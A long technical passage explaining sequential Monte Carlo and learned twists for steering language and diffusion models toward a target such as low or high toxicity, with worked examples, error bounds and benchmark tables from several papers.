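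If the sampler resamples at this point, each of the four new particles is a copy of an A particle with probability 0.794. The expected number of A particles rises from 2 to about 3.2. The new set contains four A particles with probability 0.40, three with probability 0.41, and none with probability 0.002. Each new particle has weight 0.3152.

The ending does not affect the weight, so the sampler can resample as soon as it has computed the two sums, before it draws any endings. It then draws a separate ending for each copy of A, so the copies don't all share one. In a text this short, resampling gives the same chance of returning an A text as a single weighted draw would. In a longer text, most of the particles would continue from the better opening after resampling.

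### What the sampler guarantees

The even split was lucky, since each particle starts with A or B at random. Here are all the possible splits with four particles and no resampling:

| Particles starting with A | Probability | Estimate of Z | ESS | Chance of returning an A text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0625 | 0.1296 | 4.00 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.2500 | 0.2224 | 2.63 | 0.563 |
| 2 | 0.3750 | 0.3152 | 2.97 | 0.794 |
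| 3 | 0.2500 | 0.4080 | 3.46 | 0.921 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.5008 | 4.00 | 1.000 |
| Average over runs | | 0.3152 | | 0.731 |

The first guarantee is that the estimate of Z is unbiased for any number of particles, even one, which means its expected value over runs is exactly Z. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased with resampling. A single run can still be far off, as the top and bottom rows show.

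The returned text has a weaker guarantee. With four particles it starts with A 73.1% of the time, compared with 79.4% under the target. McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, describe the approximation as consistent but biased, meaning that it is somewhat wrong for any finite N and approaches the target as N grows. In the example it approaches quickly:

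| N | Probability of A | Mean φ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (guidance alone) | 0.500 | 0.799 |
| 2 | 0.647 | 0.858 |
| 4 | 0.731 | 0.892 |
| 16 | 0.782 | 0.912 |
| Target | 0.794 | 0.917 |

The bias arises because every run returns exactly one text, however good or bad its particles are. A run with no A particles has a low estimate of Z and should count for less than the others. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a remedy that accepts a run's output with probability proportional to the run's estimate of Z and otherwise starts over. In the example, accepting with probability (estimate of Z) / 0.5008 makes the output follow the target exactly and takes 1.6 runs on average. The rule needs an upper limit on the estimate, which is easy to find for four texts but hard for a language model.

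Both guarantees require two conditions. The proposal must be able to produce every text that has positive target probability, and a token shortlist can violate this condition. The prefix score ψ must also never be 0 for a prefix that could still become an acceptable text, because the sampler would permanently drop that particle. Otherwise, ψ can be badly wrong without affecting either guarantee, though it does affect how many particles the sampler needs.

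Golowich and colleagues give a bound for a sampler that uses the base model as its proposal and resamples at every step:

error ≤ √(H² · C · (1 + D) / N)

The error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the sampler and the target give to any set of texts. H is the number of steps, C is the largest factor by which the target raises a token's probability above the base model's, and D bounds the error in the prefix scores. With perfect scores, 20 tokens and C = 2, the bound calls for 80,000 particles to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. This is a worst-case figure, and the way it scales is more useful. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of particles the bound calls for.

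*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) gives a less favorable rate because it lets scoring errors compound from step to step. If the scores have a relative error of up to ε at each step, the number of particles it shows to be sufficient grows by a factor of at least (1 + ε)^6 with each additional step, or about 1.34 when ε = 0.05. The paper also proves that no sampler can avoid exponential growth in the worst case, although better scores slow it.

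None of these results guarantees that a particular output is non-toxic. Even a perfect sampler would sometimes return the toxic text, because the soft target never rules it out. A real sampler can also end up with N toxic particles, and step 7 still returns one of them. A hard cut-off would make this failure visible by setting every weight to 0, but a soft score doesn't, so the program has to check the score of the text it returns.

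### When to resample

Resampling after every token reacts fastest when a continuation turns toxic, but it also discards particles at random. Even if four particles have equal weights, so that resampling gains nothing, drawing four times with replacement leaves only 2.7 different ones on average. If the sampler resamples at every token, most of the particles may soon share the same opening.

The usual solution is the threshold in step 5. Xefteri and colleagues resample when the ESS falls below a quarter of N, while Loula and colleagues mention a third. McCurdy and colleagues use the GenLM Control library, where the default is a half. In the example, an ESS of 2.97 is 74% of N, so none of these thresholds would trigger resampling, and the sampler would carry the unequal weights through to the final draw.

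*Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) lists stratified, residual and systematic resampling as alternatives to the independent draws in step 5, which are known as multinomial resampling. These alternatives give each particle the same number of copies on average, but the number varies less. For example, systematic resampling keeps exactly one copy of each particle when all the weights are equal.

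The sampler can also wait for a natural boundary in the text before comparing particles. In LLaMPPL, the software behind *Self-Steering Language Models* (2025), a programmer can define a step as a token, a phrase or any other unit. When Loula and colleagues generate Python, they extend each particle to the end of a line of code before comparing them, because a half-written line usually cannot run and its score would be little use.

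For prose, the obvious equivalent is the end of a sentence, since a finished sentence is much easier to score than a partial one. Particles reach the end of a sentence after different numbers of tokens, so those that finish first have to wait for the rest. If a particle's text becomes abusive early in a long sentence, the sampler wastes computation on it until the sentence ends.

A sampler can use both block boundaries and an ESS threshold to decide when to resample. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* checks the ESS only after each block of B tokens. *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also checks once per block, so that each particle's confidence score can build up over a longer stretch before resampling. With four particles, the self-rewarding sampler's final ESS ranges from 2.65 to 3.52 across four maths and coding benchmarks.

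These values show that no single particle dominates at the end, but ESS measures only how even the weights are. Four copies of the same text have an ESS of 4. In the table of splits, four particles that all start with B also have an ESS of 4, although that run never sampled the better opening.

### From word-length limits to code and molecules

*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to Transformer language models as a general way to enforce constraints. In one example, LLaMA must continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. Blocking forbidden tokens one at a time leads to dead ends such as "30-yr fixed mortg", because "mortg" breaks the limit only when the next token extends it.

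SMC keeps the blocking as its proposal and multiplies each particle's weight by the total probability of the permitted tokens under the base model. If the permitted continuations of "mortg" had a combined probability of 0.01, the particle's weight would fall to a hundredth of its previous value, and resampling would probably replace the particle. This is the same correction as the 0.5008 and 0.1296 in the example, applied to a hard constraint.

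Lew and colleagues also reduced computation by caching the network's internal results for prefixes that several particles share. To preserve variety, they replaced ordinary resampling with a scheme that extends several clones of each particle and then selects N of them without repeats. The evidence in their workshop paper is limited to sample outputs and one small measurement. When Loula and colleagues later tried the no-repeat scheme on database queries, it scored 0.607, compared with 0.620 for ordinary resampling, with overlapping confidence intervals.

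Loula and colleagues turned the approach into a system for harder problems and tested it on four tasks. In goal inference, the model translates a description of a block-stacking problem into a formal goal, and a simulator checks the partial answer against a known plan. In molecular synthesis, the model writes molecules in a text notation, and a validator rejects partial strings that cannot be completed into valid molecules. In data science, the model writes Python, and the system runs the partial program on a test case. In text-to-SQL, the model writes database queries, and a checker tests whether each column belongs to the table named in the query.

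The table gives accuracy with 10 particles, except for molecules, where the score is a standard measure of drug-likeness from 0 to 1.

| Method | Goal inference | Molecules | Data science | Text-to-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Grammar enforced token by token | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| Importance sampling with all checks | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
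| SMC with all checks | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

The last two rows differ only in resampling, which clearly helps on the first two tasks, helps somewhat less on data science, and doesn't help on database queries. It also saves computation. On molecules, SMC with 5 particles scored 0.552, while importance sampling with 50 scored 0.389. But when Xefteri and colleagues steered sentence structure, SMC did slightly worse than importance sampling in the settings where the prompt contained five examples.

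These tasks suit SMC well because a program can check an unfinished answer, often with a definite result. A toxicity classifier's scores are graded and sometimes wrong, so steering toward low toxicity may not produce gains this large.

### Does a closer match to the target explain the gains?

Loula and colleagues argue that the gains come from sampling closer to the target. To test this, they used the weights to compare divergences without knowing Z. The log of the estimate of Z, averaged over many runs, is at most log Z, and the gap is at least as large as the divergence of the sampler's output from the target. In the two-token example, log Z is −1.15. The average is −1.37 with one particle and −1.20 with four, so the bound is tighter with four. Z is the same for every method on a given problem, so a higher average suggests a closer match to the target.

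The test covered one representative problem from each task, with 100 runs per method. On all four problems, the methods that corrected the weights matched the target better than the one that didn't. Adding resampling improved the match further for goal inference and data science but made no significant difference for molecules or database queries.

The molecules result fits their explanation poorly. Resampling raised the score from 0.404 to 0.577, its largest gain on any task, without a measurably closer match. With only one problem per task, the test may have missed a real difference. Resampling may also help for some other reason, such as removing invalid molecules early.

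Their second piece of evidence covers all the problems. They grouped equivalent answers, added up the weights in each group and compared the totals with the scores. For molecules, the correlation was 0.83 with SMC and 0.57 with importance sampling. For database queries, where resampling did not help, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.81 and 0.80. These results are consistent with the argument, but a correlation between weight and score does not show that a closer match caused the gains.

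Golowich and colleagues found that SMC with 32 particles beat best-of-32 on most of the maths problems in the Math500 benchmark. However, the prefix scores that should have brought the sampler closest to its target did not give the highest accuracy, and scores with larger divergences often did better. In a separate test with a known target, better prefix scores did reduce the sampling error, as the theory predicts. Task accuracy is therefore an unreliable measure of how well a sampler matches its target, so the match should be tested separately.

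McCurdy and colleagues have since used GenLM Control to make small models include particular grammar points in conversations with language learners. With a half-billion-parameter model, 58% of replies contained the required construction when the sampler used one particle, and 98% did when it used eight.

They also compared SMC with an earlier system that steers Llama 3.1 8B with FUDGE. On replies that had to include between one and six constructions, FUDGE averaged 69.1%. SMC reached 53.3% with two particles, 67.5% with four and 71.6% with eight. SMC needed no trained classifier, but it beat FUDGE only with eight particles, which meant generating eight replies instead of one.

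## Scoring text that is not finished

A particle sampler decides which unfinished texts to copy by estimating how toxic each will be when complete. The obvious estimate, the toxicity classifier's score for the text so far, can be badly wrong because the classifier was trained on complete comments.

### Openings that usually end badly

The opening "I'm not racist, but" contains no abusive words, so a classifier may well score it as harmless, yet many of its continuations are offensive. If the classifier returns φ = 0.9 for the opening while the base model's completions average 0.4, the sampler keeps this particle and may copy it. Its weight falls only when the insult appears several tokens later, and by then most of the particles may share the opening. The classifier can also make the opposite error. It may score "The word 'idiot' comes from" as rude, although that opening probably leads to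 a harmless note on the word's Greek origin.

Moderation systems that check a chatbot's reply while it is still appearing have the same problem. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that some developers apply classifiers built for complete replies to partial ones, and that these classifiers tend to flag harm late. In the paper's own dataset, only 46% of the sentences in a typical group of harmful replies are harmful. A monitor trained for partial text still reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) above 0.95 after seeing 18% of the reply on average. Early text therefore seems to contain useful information about the ending, though some of the monitor's accuracy may come from the prompt, which it also sees, since nearly all the harmful replies answer harmful prompts.

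Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, train a moderator to forecast whether an unfinished reply will become unsafe. Their example is "To build a bomb, first you must", which contains no instructions yet but is likely to continue with some. Their 8-billion-parameter moderator flagged 92.6% of 813 unsafe replies by the end of the first harmful passage. A moderator of the same size that detects when a reply has already become unsafe flagged 89.9% by that point. The two also differ in their underlying network and training data, so forecasting may not explain the whole difference.

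### The optimal twist and its recursion

The forecast that Kavumba and colleagues use is close to what the particle sampler needs. In the previous section, the twist entered the weights as ψ^α. Most learning methods estimate this whole factor at once, so write Ψ(prefix) for ψ(prefix)^α. Zhao and colleagues prove that the best choice, the optimal twist, is the expected final score over the base model's continuations:

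Ψ*(prefix) = average of φ(x)^α over the texts x that the base model writes after the prefix

This is the look-ahead average that gives the exact rule for each token under the target. It also satisfies a recursion, which starts from Ψ*(x) = φ(x)^α for a finished text and works backwards:

Ψ*(prefix) = Σ p0(next token | prefix) · Ψ*(prefix + next token), summed over the vocabulary

In the two-token example at α = 4, the averages from the earlier sections are the values of Ψ*: 0.5008 after A and 0.1296 after B. One more step of the recursion gives 0.5 × 0.5008 + 0.5 × 0.1296 = 0.3152 for the empty text, which is Z.

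As with guidance, φ has to be raised to the power α before it is averaged. So when the strength α is not 1, training the twist directly on φ^α is better than raising a prediction of φ to the power α.

If a sampler draws each token in proportion to p0 · Ψ*, every particle ends with weight Z, so the effective sample size stays at N. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted SMC* (2026) describes the same property for diffusion models, and its central problem is how to learn a function like Ψ* stably from a limited number of samples.

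The overall scale of a twist does not matter. Doubling Ψ for every prefix of a given length doubles all the weights at that step without changing their ratios, so a learning method only has to get the ratios of Ψ between those prefixes right.

### What a wrong twist costs

A wrong twist makes the weights more uneven but does not change the target, as McCurdy and colleagues also note. In the example, suppose the base model is the proposal and we resample once, after the first token. A particle that starts with A gets the weight Ψ(A) after that token, and its ending then multiplies this weight by φ^4 / Ψ(A). The product is φ^4 for any value of Ψ(A).

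The table compares three twists at α = 4, for a very large number of particles.

| Twist | Ψ(A) | Ψ(B) | Share of A after resampling | Final ESS / N | Final probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.5008 | 0.1296 | 79% | 56% | 0.794 |
| Same for both | 1 | 1 | 50% | 38% | 0.794 |
| Reversed | 0.1296 | 0.5008 | 21% | 16% | 0.794 |

The reversed twist removes most of the A particles, and the few that survive get large weights at the end to make up for it. The answer is still right, but the reversed twist needs about 3.5 times as many particles as the optimal twist to reach the same effective sample size.

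With few particles, this waste causes error, because the final weights cannot restore an opening that no particle has. When the sampler has only four particles, the reversed twist leaves no A particle after resampling in 42% of runs, compared with 7% for the optimal twist.

All of this depends on using the real score φ(x)^α at the last token. If a program uses the learned twist there too, to avoid a classifier call, the twist's errors don't cancel and the sampler targets a different distribution.

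### Finishing the text, or learning to predict the score

Applying the classifier to the prefix needs no training and takes one classifier call per particle at each step, but it scores only the text generated so far.

A more accurate method has the base model finish each prefix several times, scores the completions and averages φ^α. The average approaches the optimal twist as the number of completions grows, but the method requires generating far more text. Eight particles of 50 tokens contain 400 tokens in total, and finishing each particle four times after every token would take another 39,200.

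The completions must come from the base model, because the average used for a twist should reflect that model's habits. Kavumba and colleagues instead sample 16 per prefix from four different models, because they do not want their moderator to depend on one model's habits. With a hard cut-off and only four completions, all four completions may fail by chance. The estimate is then 0, and the sampler drops a prefix that could still have succeeded. A small positive floor on the estimate prevents this.

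Training a network moves most of the computation to before the sampler runs. FUDGE trains its network by giving each prefix the label of the whole text. The prediction that minimizes its loss for a prefix is the average label of the training texts that start with that prefix. If the base model generated those texts and the labels are φ, this average is the optimal twist at α = 1.

Kavumba and colleagues object that copying a text's final label to all its prefixes marks openings such as "I" and "The" as unsafe whenever the full text is unsafe. In a large sample from the base model, these errors should mostly average out, since the same words also open harmless texts. The objection matters more for long prefixes that occur only once in the training data, and so have a single noisy label, and for datasets with an artificially high share of toxic texts.

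Soft Q-learning, a method from reinforcement learning, trains the network to satisfy the recursion. For each prefix, it minimizes

[log Σ p0(next token | prefix) · Ψ(prefix + next token) − log Ψ(prefix)]²

and at the last token it compares log Ψ with the real log φ^α. The training procedure treats the sum as fixed, so that only the prediction for the shorter prefix moves. The sum covers every possible next token instead of just the one that the model happened to draw, which reduces noise. However, the real score enters only at the end and reaches the earlier tokens through a chain of the network's own estimates, so a mistake near the end can spread backwards.

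### Contrastive twist learning

Zhao and colleagues propose a method that compares whole distributions of prefixes. A twist defines a distribution over prefixes of each length:

twisted(prefix) ∝ p0(prefix) · Ψ(prefix)

With the optimal twist, this equals the distribution of prefixes under the target. Contrastive twist learning minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target's prefixes to the twisted ones, added up over all lengths. The update to the network's parameters is

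average of ∇log Ψ over target prefixes − average of ∇log Ψ over twisted prefixes

where ∇log Ψ is the direction in which the parameters must move to raise log Ψ for a given prefix. The first term raises the twist on openings of texts from the target. The second comes from differentiating the normalizing constant, and it lowers the twist on openings that the current twist favors. An opening that is equally common in both sets gets pushed up as much as down, so training settles when the two distributions match.

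Suppose training in the two-token example starts with Ψ = 1 for both first tokens. The twisted distribution then gives A a probability of 0.5, while the target gives it 0.794. The first update raises log Ψ(A) in proportion to 0.794 − 0.5 = 0.294 and lowers log Ψ(B) by the same amount. The updates stop when Ψ(A) is 3.86 times Ψ(B), the ratio of 0.5008 to 0.1296.

The first term needs samples from the target, which are what the sampler is supposed to produce. Rejection sampling can supply them when acceptable texts are common enough. Otherwise, Zhao and colleagues generate a batch of complete texts with the current sampler, weight them by the real score φ^α, and cut them into prefixes, giving each prefix the weight of its full text. For the second term, they weight prefixes by the current twist.

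Training the twist starts slowly when the target is rare. If the target is a hard cut-off and no text in the batch passes it, all the weights are 0 and the batch provides no training signal. A graded score avoids this problem because some texts score better than others even in a poor batch.

The network's size is a separate choice. Zhao and colleagues found that a single linear layer on top of the base model was too limited, while a three-layer network there generally did well with little extra computation. A separate copy of the whole model roughly doubled the computation for each forward pass and did not always do better, although they used one for their main toxicity comparison. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), which builds on their framework, describes the same trade-off between limited capacity and a second forward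 pass.

### Predicted clean texts in diffusion models

A partly masked text is even less like the complete text a toxicity classifier is built to score, since half of its words may be missing. The definition of the optimal twist still applies, though. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) defines it as the expected final weight if the model fills in the missing words through its own remaining steps.

The usual approximation takes advantage of the fact that the network already predicts a distribution for every masked position. The sampler draws M complete texts from these predictions, scores each with the classifier and averages:

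Ψ(partly masked text) ≈ (1/M) · Σ φ(predicted clean text)^α

This takes M classifier calls but no further runs of the diffusion model. But the sampler fills in the positions independently, so the predicted texts may contain word combinations that the model would be unlikely to produce if it filled them in gradually. The error should be largest early on, when most positions are still masked.

Unfinished images take less computation to score than unfinished text, as Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion*. An image diffusion model can compute one average predicted image and score that. Words such as "laundry" and a swear word can't be averaged, so a text sampler has to draw several concrete versions.

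### Toxic stories with a small model

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues tested learned twists on TinyStories, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. Every story started with "Once upon a time, there was a", and an open toxicity classifier scored each one. They tried to make the stories toxic as a test of sampling rare text.

The first experiment accepted a text only if its ten generated tokens brought the classifier's probability of toxicity above 99%. Such texts are so rare that exact rejection sampling can take hundreds of thousands of draws to find one. Importance sampling from the base model generally found none. With the same proposal, resampling guided by a contrastive twist came close to exact sampling, given enough particles.

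Training the twist took 5,000 updates with 1,000 particles each, or about five million short texts. If rejection sampling takes 100,000 draws to produce one exact sample, it could have produced about 50 acceptable stories from that many texts. Learning a twist makes sense here only if someone wants many more than 50.

The second experiment compared ways to learn the twists. It used the graded target at α = 1 and 20 generated tokens, and each method had 2,048 updates and five random seeds. Zhao and colleagues used each learned twist to adjust the base model's token probabilities, generated texts without resampling, and measured how far those texts were from the target. This measurement requires log Z, which they estimated from upper and lower bounds.

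The comparison also includes SIXO, PPO and DPG. SIXO trains the twist to distinguish prefixes of target texts from ordinary base-model prefixes. PPO and DPG are reinforcement learning methods that train the token probabilities directly.

| Method | KL(sampler ‖ target) | KL(target ‖ sampler) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| Soft Q-learning | 1.52 | 1.42 |
| SIXO | 1.71 | 1.98 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 | 2.00 |
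| DPG | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 |

Both columns are 0 for a perfect match, but they penalize different failures. KL(sampler ‖ target) averages over texts the sampler writes and is high when the sampler often writes texts that are rare under the target. A sampler could do fairly well on it by repeatedly writing one kind of toxic story. KL(target ‖ sampler) averages over texts from the target and is high when the sampler misses some of them.

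PPO has the lowest divergence in the first column and contrastive learning has the lowest in the second, and each was trained to minimize that divergence. The second column matters more for a particle sampler, because resampling and weighting can remove bad texts but cannot add missing ones.

FUDGE does poorly in both columns, probably in part because it learns from ordinary continuations, very few of which are toxic, and the fixed number of updates may have been too small for it. Contrastive learning's lead over the other methods also depends on how much training they get. In a separate comparison with fewer training samples, contrastive learning had divergences of 2.99 and 3.22, worse than SIXO (2.70 and 3.05) and DPG (2.35 and 2.48).

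Zhao and colleagues also give a sample story at α = 10, in which a girl named Lily gets her thumb stuck in her shoe, cries, and has to go to the hospital. The classifier gives the story an 88% probability of being toxic, which they suggest is due to words such as "suck", "hurt" and "scared". The sampler worked as intended, since the text scores high and still reads like a TinyStories story, but few people would call it toxic. With a better twist, the sampler more reliably produces text that the classifier scores highly, including text that it scores wrongly.

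### Refining the base model along with the twist

At α = 10, toxic TinyStories texts are hard to find. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, measured how hard with rejection sampling:

| α | Attempts accepted | Mean toxicity of accepted texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.99% | 0.378 |
| 10 | 0.06% | 0.913 |

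With so few useful examples, a small twist network learns little. To address this, they bring the base model closer to the target in rounds. They learn a twist, generate texts with the particle sampler, and fine-tune the base model on those texts. Then they learn a new twist for the fine-tuned model and repeat.

Fine-tuning alone would shift the target, because the target is defined relative to the original p0. They correct for this by replacing the score with

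p0(x) · φ(x)^α / p_new(x)

where p_new is the fine-tuned model. Multiplying this by p_new(x) gives back p0(x) · φ(x)^α. The original model therefore has to stay available for computing the weights.

The divergence KL(target ‖ sampler) of the twisted proposal fell from 7.971 to 7.030 after one round and to 7.016 after two, so the first round produced nearly all of the gain. If the number of samples needed grows exponentially with this divergence, as the previous section described for importance sampling, the total reduction would cut that number by a factor of about 2.6. In tests with 20 to 1,000 particles, the later rounds came closer to the target's toxicity and did reasonably well even with few particles. With 50 particles, the method also matched the target's mix of toxicity and variety better than DPO and GRPO, two standard fine-tuning methods.

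A divergence of 7 is still large. The method also lacks one advantage of steering, because it changes the weights of the model that generates the text and would need new rounds of fine-tuning for a different constraint.

### Contrastive learning for diffusion models

Kim, Yoon and colleagues apply the contrastive update to masked diffusion models. The two terms are the same, except that partly masked texts replace prefixes. The researchers obtain examples for the first term differently, by taking a finished text from the target and masking it again at random, to any degree. Each masked version is a valid training example, so one text that took a lot of compute to produce can serve for many updates.

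The finished texts come from a particle sampler that scores predicted clean texts. Using the untrained twist to select its own examples from the start does not work. In a test with toxic text, this gave a held-out toxicity score of only 0.214 with four particles, compared with 0.807 for the normal procedure.

The twist is a small network attached to the last layer of the diffusion model, so it can use what the model has already computed. In the toxicity experiment, it takes 0.101 milliseconds, or 0.7% of one forward pass of the model. The overhead stays under 5% of a forward pass in all four of the paper's applications, including one with an 8-billion-parameter language model.

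The toxicity test uses 15 prompts with 20 runs per prompt, and each run generates 100 tokens in 100 steps. One classifier steers the sampler and a held-out classifier checks the result. The main comparison is with a twist with the same architecture but trained by regression on averages of φ^α.

| Particles | Steering score, contrastive | Steering score, regression | Held-out score, contrastive | Held-out score, regression |
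|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.507 | −4.237 | 0.807 | 0.537 |
| 8 | −0.634 | −1.523 | 0.887 | 0.817 |
| 16 | −0.229 | −0.485 | 0.933 | 0.933 |

The steering score is negative, with 0 apparently the maximum, and the base model averages −9.465. The contrastive twist has a large advantage with four particles, but with 16 there is no difference on the held-out classifier. This is expected if both samplers have the same target and the better twist only reduces the number of particles needed to reach it.

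At equal running time, the contrastive twist also beat best-of-N and samplers that scored one or four predicted clean texts at every step. But it leaves the weights quite uneven. In the toxicity runs, the effective sample size averaged 7% to 25% of the number of particles at the reported points, and the sampler resampled at 92% of the steps. The proposal was the base model, which rarely writes toxic text on its own.

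The twist also depends on the quality of its training signal. When Kim, Yoon and colleagues used a sixteenth of the usual number of target texts, the held-out score with 16 particles fell from 0.933 to 0.797. Adding random noise to the steering classifier lowered the score to 0.730.

Whether training a twist is worthwhile depends largely on how slow the classifier is. For toxic text, drawing one particle takes 1.437 seconds with the learned twist and 1.864 seconds when the sampler scores one predicted text per step. Training takes 6.73 hours, so it saves computing time overall only after 56,727 particles, or about 3,500 runs with 16 particles each. For protein design, where one evaluation of the score takes more than a second, training saves time after 202 particles.

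## Choosing how new text is proposed

The toxicity runs at the end of the previous section had low effective sample sizes even with a well-trained twist, because they drew new text from a base model that rarely produces toxic text. A proposal that produces suitable text more often needs fewer particles.

### How the proposal sets the number of particles

Zijing Ou, Chinmay Pani and Yingzhen Li put a formula on this in *Inference-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion Models via Importance Weighting*, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. Let q* be the ideal proposal, the one that gives every particle the same weight. For any other proposal q,

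average squared weight = (average weight)² · [1 + χ²(q* ‖ q)]

where χ²(q* ‖ q) = Σ q*(x)²/q(x) − 1, which is 0 only when q equals q*. They derive this for a single step, but the same algebra works for whole texts, with the target as q*. With many particles and no resampling, the effective sample size is then N / (1 + χ²). In the two-token example at α = 4, χ² is 1.60 for the base model and 0.35 for guidance, so the effective sample size is 38% of N for the first and 74% for the second.

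Since q is in the denominator, a text with high probability under the target and almost none under the proposal can make χ² very large. A proposal that is too varied is therefore safer than one that is too narrow.

With a hard cut-off and the base model as proposal, the effective sample size is the number of texts that pass. Of 1,000 texts from the unsteered MDLM, about 992 would pass a cut-off for non-toxic text and about 8 would pass one for toxic text. Better proposals can therefore help much more in the experiments below, which steer toward toxic text, than they would if most of the model's output already passed.

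### Drawing from the base model

If q is the base model, p0 cancels in the incremental weight and leaves

weight = Ψ(new text) / Ψ(old text)

where Ψ is the twist with the target strength included, as in the previous section. This is the cheapest option, with one pass of the language model and one evaluation of the twist per particle and step.

*A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) uses factors of this kind in a method called Feynman–Kac steering. The factors from all steps must multiply to φ(x)^α for the finished text. Many choices satisfy this, including the ratio above. The method can use any proposal if the weight also includes the ratio of the base model's probability to the proposal's. With eight particles, it raised the share of toxic texts from 0.3% to 64.7% without gradients, and beat both best-of-N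 and gradient guidance.

That figure depends heavily on the settings, so toxicity rates are only comparable within a paper. With eight particles and the base model as proposal, Ou and colleagues reached only 26.7% on MDLM using 100 denoising steps and a reward multiplier that rose to 5, while Yadala Chanchu and colleagues reached 57% using 50 steps and a multiplier of 10.

### The twist-induced proposal

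The twist can also help to choose the next token, instead of only judging it afterwards:

q(next token | prefix) = p0(next token | prefix) · Ψ(prefix + next token) / S(prefix)

Here S(prefix) is the sum of p0 · Ψ over the whole vocabulary. Substituting this q into the incremental weight gives

weight = S(prefix) / Ψ(prefix)

The new token no longer appears in the weight, so the weight is the same whichever token the sampler draws. Zhao and colleagues prove that no other proposal gives the one-step weight a lower variance. The proof does not cover the weight that builds up over several steps between resamplings. For that case, they suggest training a separate proposal.

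The sum requires a value of Ψ for every token in the vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues build their twist network to return all of these values in one pass, much as a language model returns its probabilities. An ordinary toxicity classifier would need a separate call for each token, and many vocabularies have more than 100,000 tokens. This is a problem at the last token, where the real score comes from a classifier. Zhao and colleagues therefore draw the last token using a learned approximation, then multiply the weight by φ(x)^α / Ψ(x) to correct for the approximation.

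In an experiment with stories that had to be more than 99% likely to be toxic, the twist-induced proposal came close to exact sampling with orders of magnitude fewer particles than the base model needed. Resampling made no visible difference, because the proposal already contained the twist's information.

With a bad twist, this proposal can be worse than the base model. If it uses the reversed twist from the previous section, with correct values for the endings, it starts with A only 21% of the time. The effective sample size falls to 32% of N, compared with 38% for the base model with no twist.

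*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* trains the proposal directly and derives the twist from it. The proposal is a language model that may start as a copy of the base model, and the twist is the proposal's probability for a token divided by the base model's. Generation then needs one language model instead of a base model plus a large twist network. The base model can evaluate the finished text in a single pass, although a sampler that resamples during generation needs the base model's probabilities sooner.

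### Guidance with a correction

Guidance can also be the proposal, as in the earlier example with four particles. The incremental weight is then

weight = [p0(next token | prefix) / guided(next token | prefix)] · Ψ(new text) / Ψ(old text)

Someone who already runs a guided model has paid most of the cost. The next section covers how well this works in practice.

To be able to propose any text the target allows, GeDi would need to sample tokens instead of always taking the most probable one. DExperts would have to drop its shortlist, or the target would have to exclude the tokens the shortlist leaves out.

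*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* shows why the correction matters by combining two GPT-2 prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", to find names that fit both. Multiplying the two next-token probabilities and rescaling at every step, as guidance does, favors bland answers such as "a great guy." over "Carl Sagan." Multiplying the probabilities of whole answers avoids this. Across 200 answers, the whole-answer scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the probabilities under a prompt that asked for a physicist and author, compared with 0.090 for the step-by-step scores. Importance weights move a sampler from the step-by-step distribution to the whole-answer distribution.

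### Gradient-based and trained proposals

A diffusion model may fill in several positions in one step, so the sum S would run over every combination of words. Ou and colleagues offer two approximations. The first treats log Ψ as a straight line around the current text:

q(new text | old text) ∝ p0(new text | old text) · exp(new text · slope)

The slope is the gradient of log Ψ at the old text, with each token written as a vector of numbers. The linear approximation is a sum of one term per position, so the sampler can adjust each position separately. Schiff and colleagues' classifier guidance uses the same approximation, but here the weight corrects the approximation error.

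This takes one forward and one backward pass through the classifier, or more if the sampler scores several predicted clean texts. It also requires a classifier with usable gradients. Drawing a predicted clean text is a discrete choice with no gradient, so Ou and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation when they compute the gradient.

Their second approximation is a trained proposal. They fine-tune a copy of the diffusion model to make the particles' weights as equal as possible, by minimizing the average of

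[log weight − F(t)]²

where F is a small network that learns the average log-weight at step t. If this loss reached 0, all particles would have equal weights at every step and the copy would be the ideal proposal. For the toxicity test, training took 250 updates on one GPU. Generation then needs no gradients, but the weight still contains the base model's probabilities.

Many masked diffusion models first fill in the positions where they are most confident, which complicates calculating the weight. If the base model and the trained copy rank the positions differently, the base model gives the copy's step a probability of zero. Ou and colleagues use the copy's choice of positions for both models and compare only the probabilities of the words.

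The test of the proposals used MDLM with 15 prompts, 20 runs per prompt and 100 tokens per text. One classifier steered the sampler, and a held-out classifier checked the results. "Distinct words" is the share of output words that differ from one another, a rough measure of variety.

| Method | Particles | Toxic, steering classifier | Toxic, held-out classifier | Perplexity | Distinct words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
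| Unsteered | 1 | 0.8% | 5.2% | 121.1 | 56% |
| Gradient proposal alone | 1 | 58.0% | 58.3% | 216.7 | 58% |
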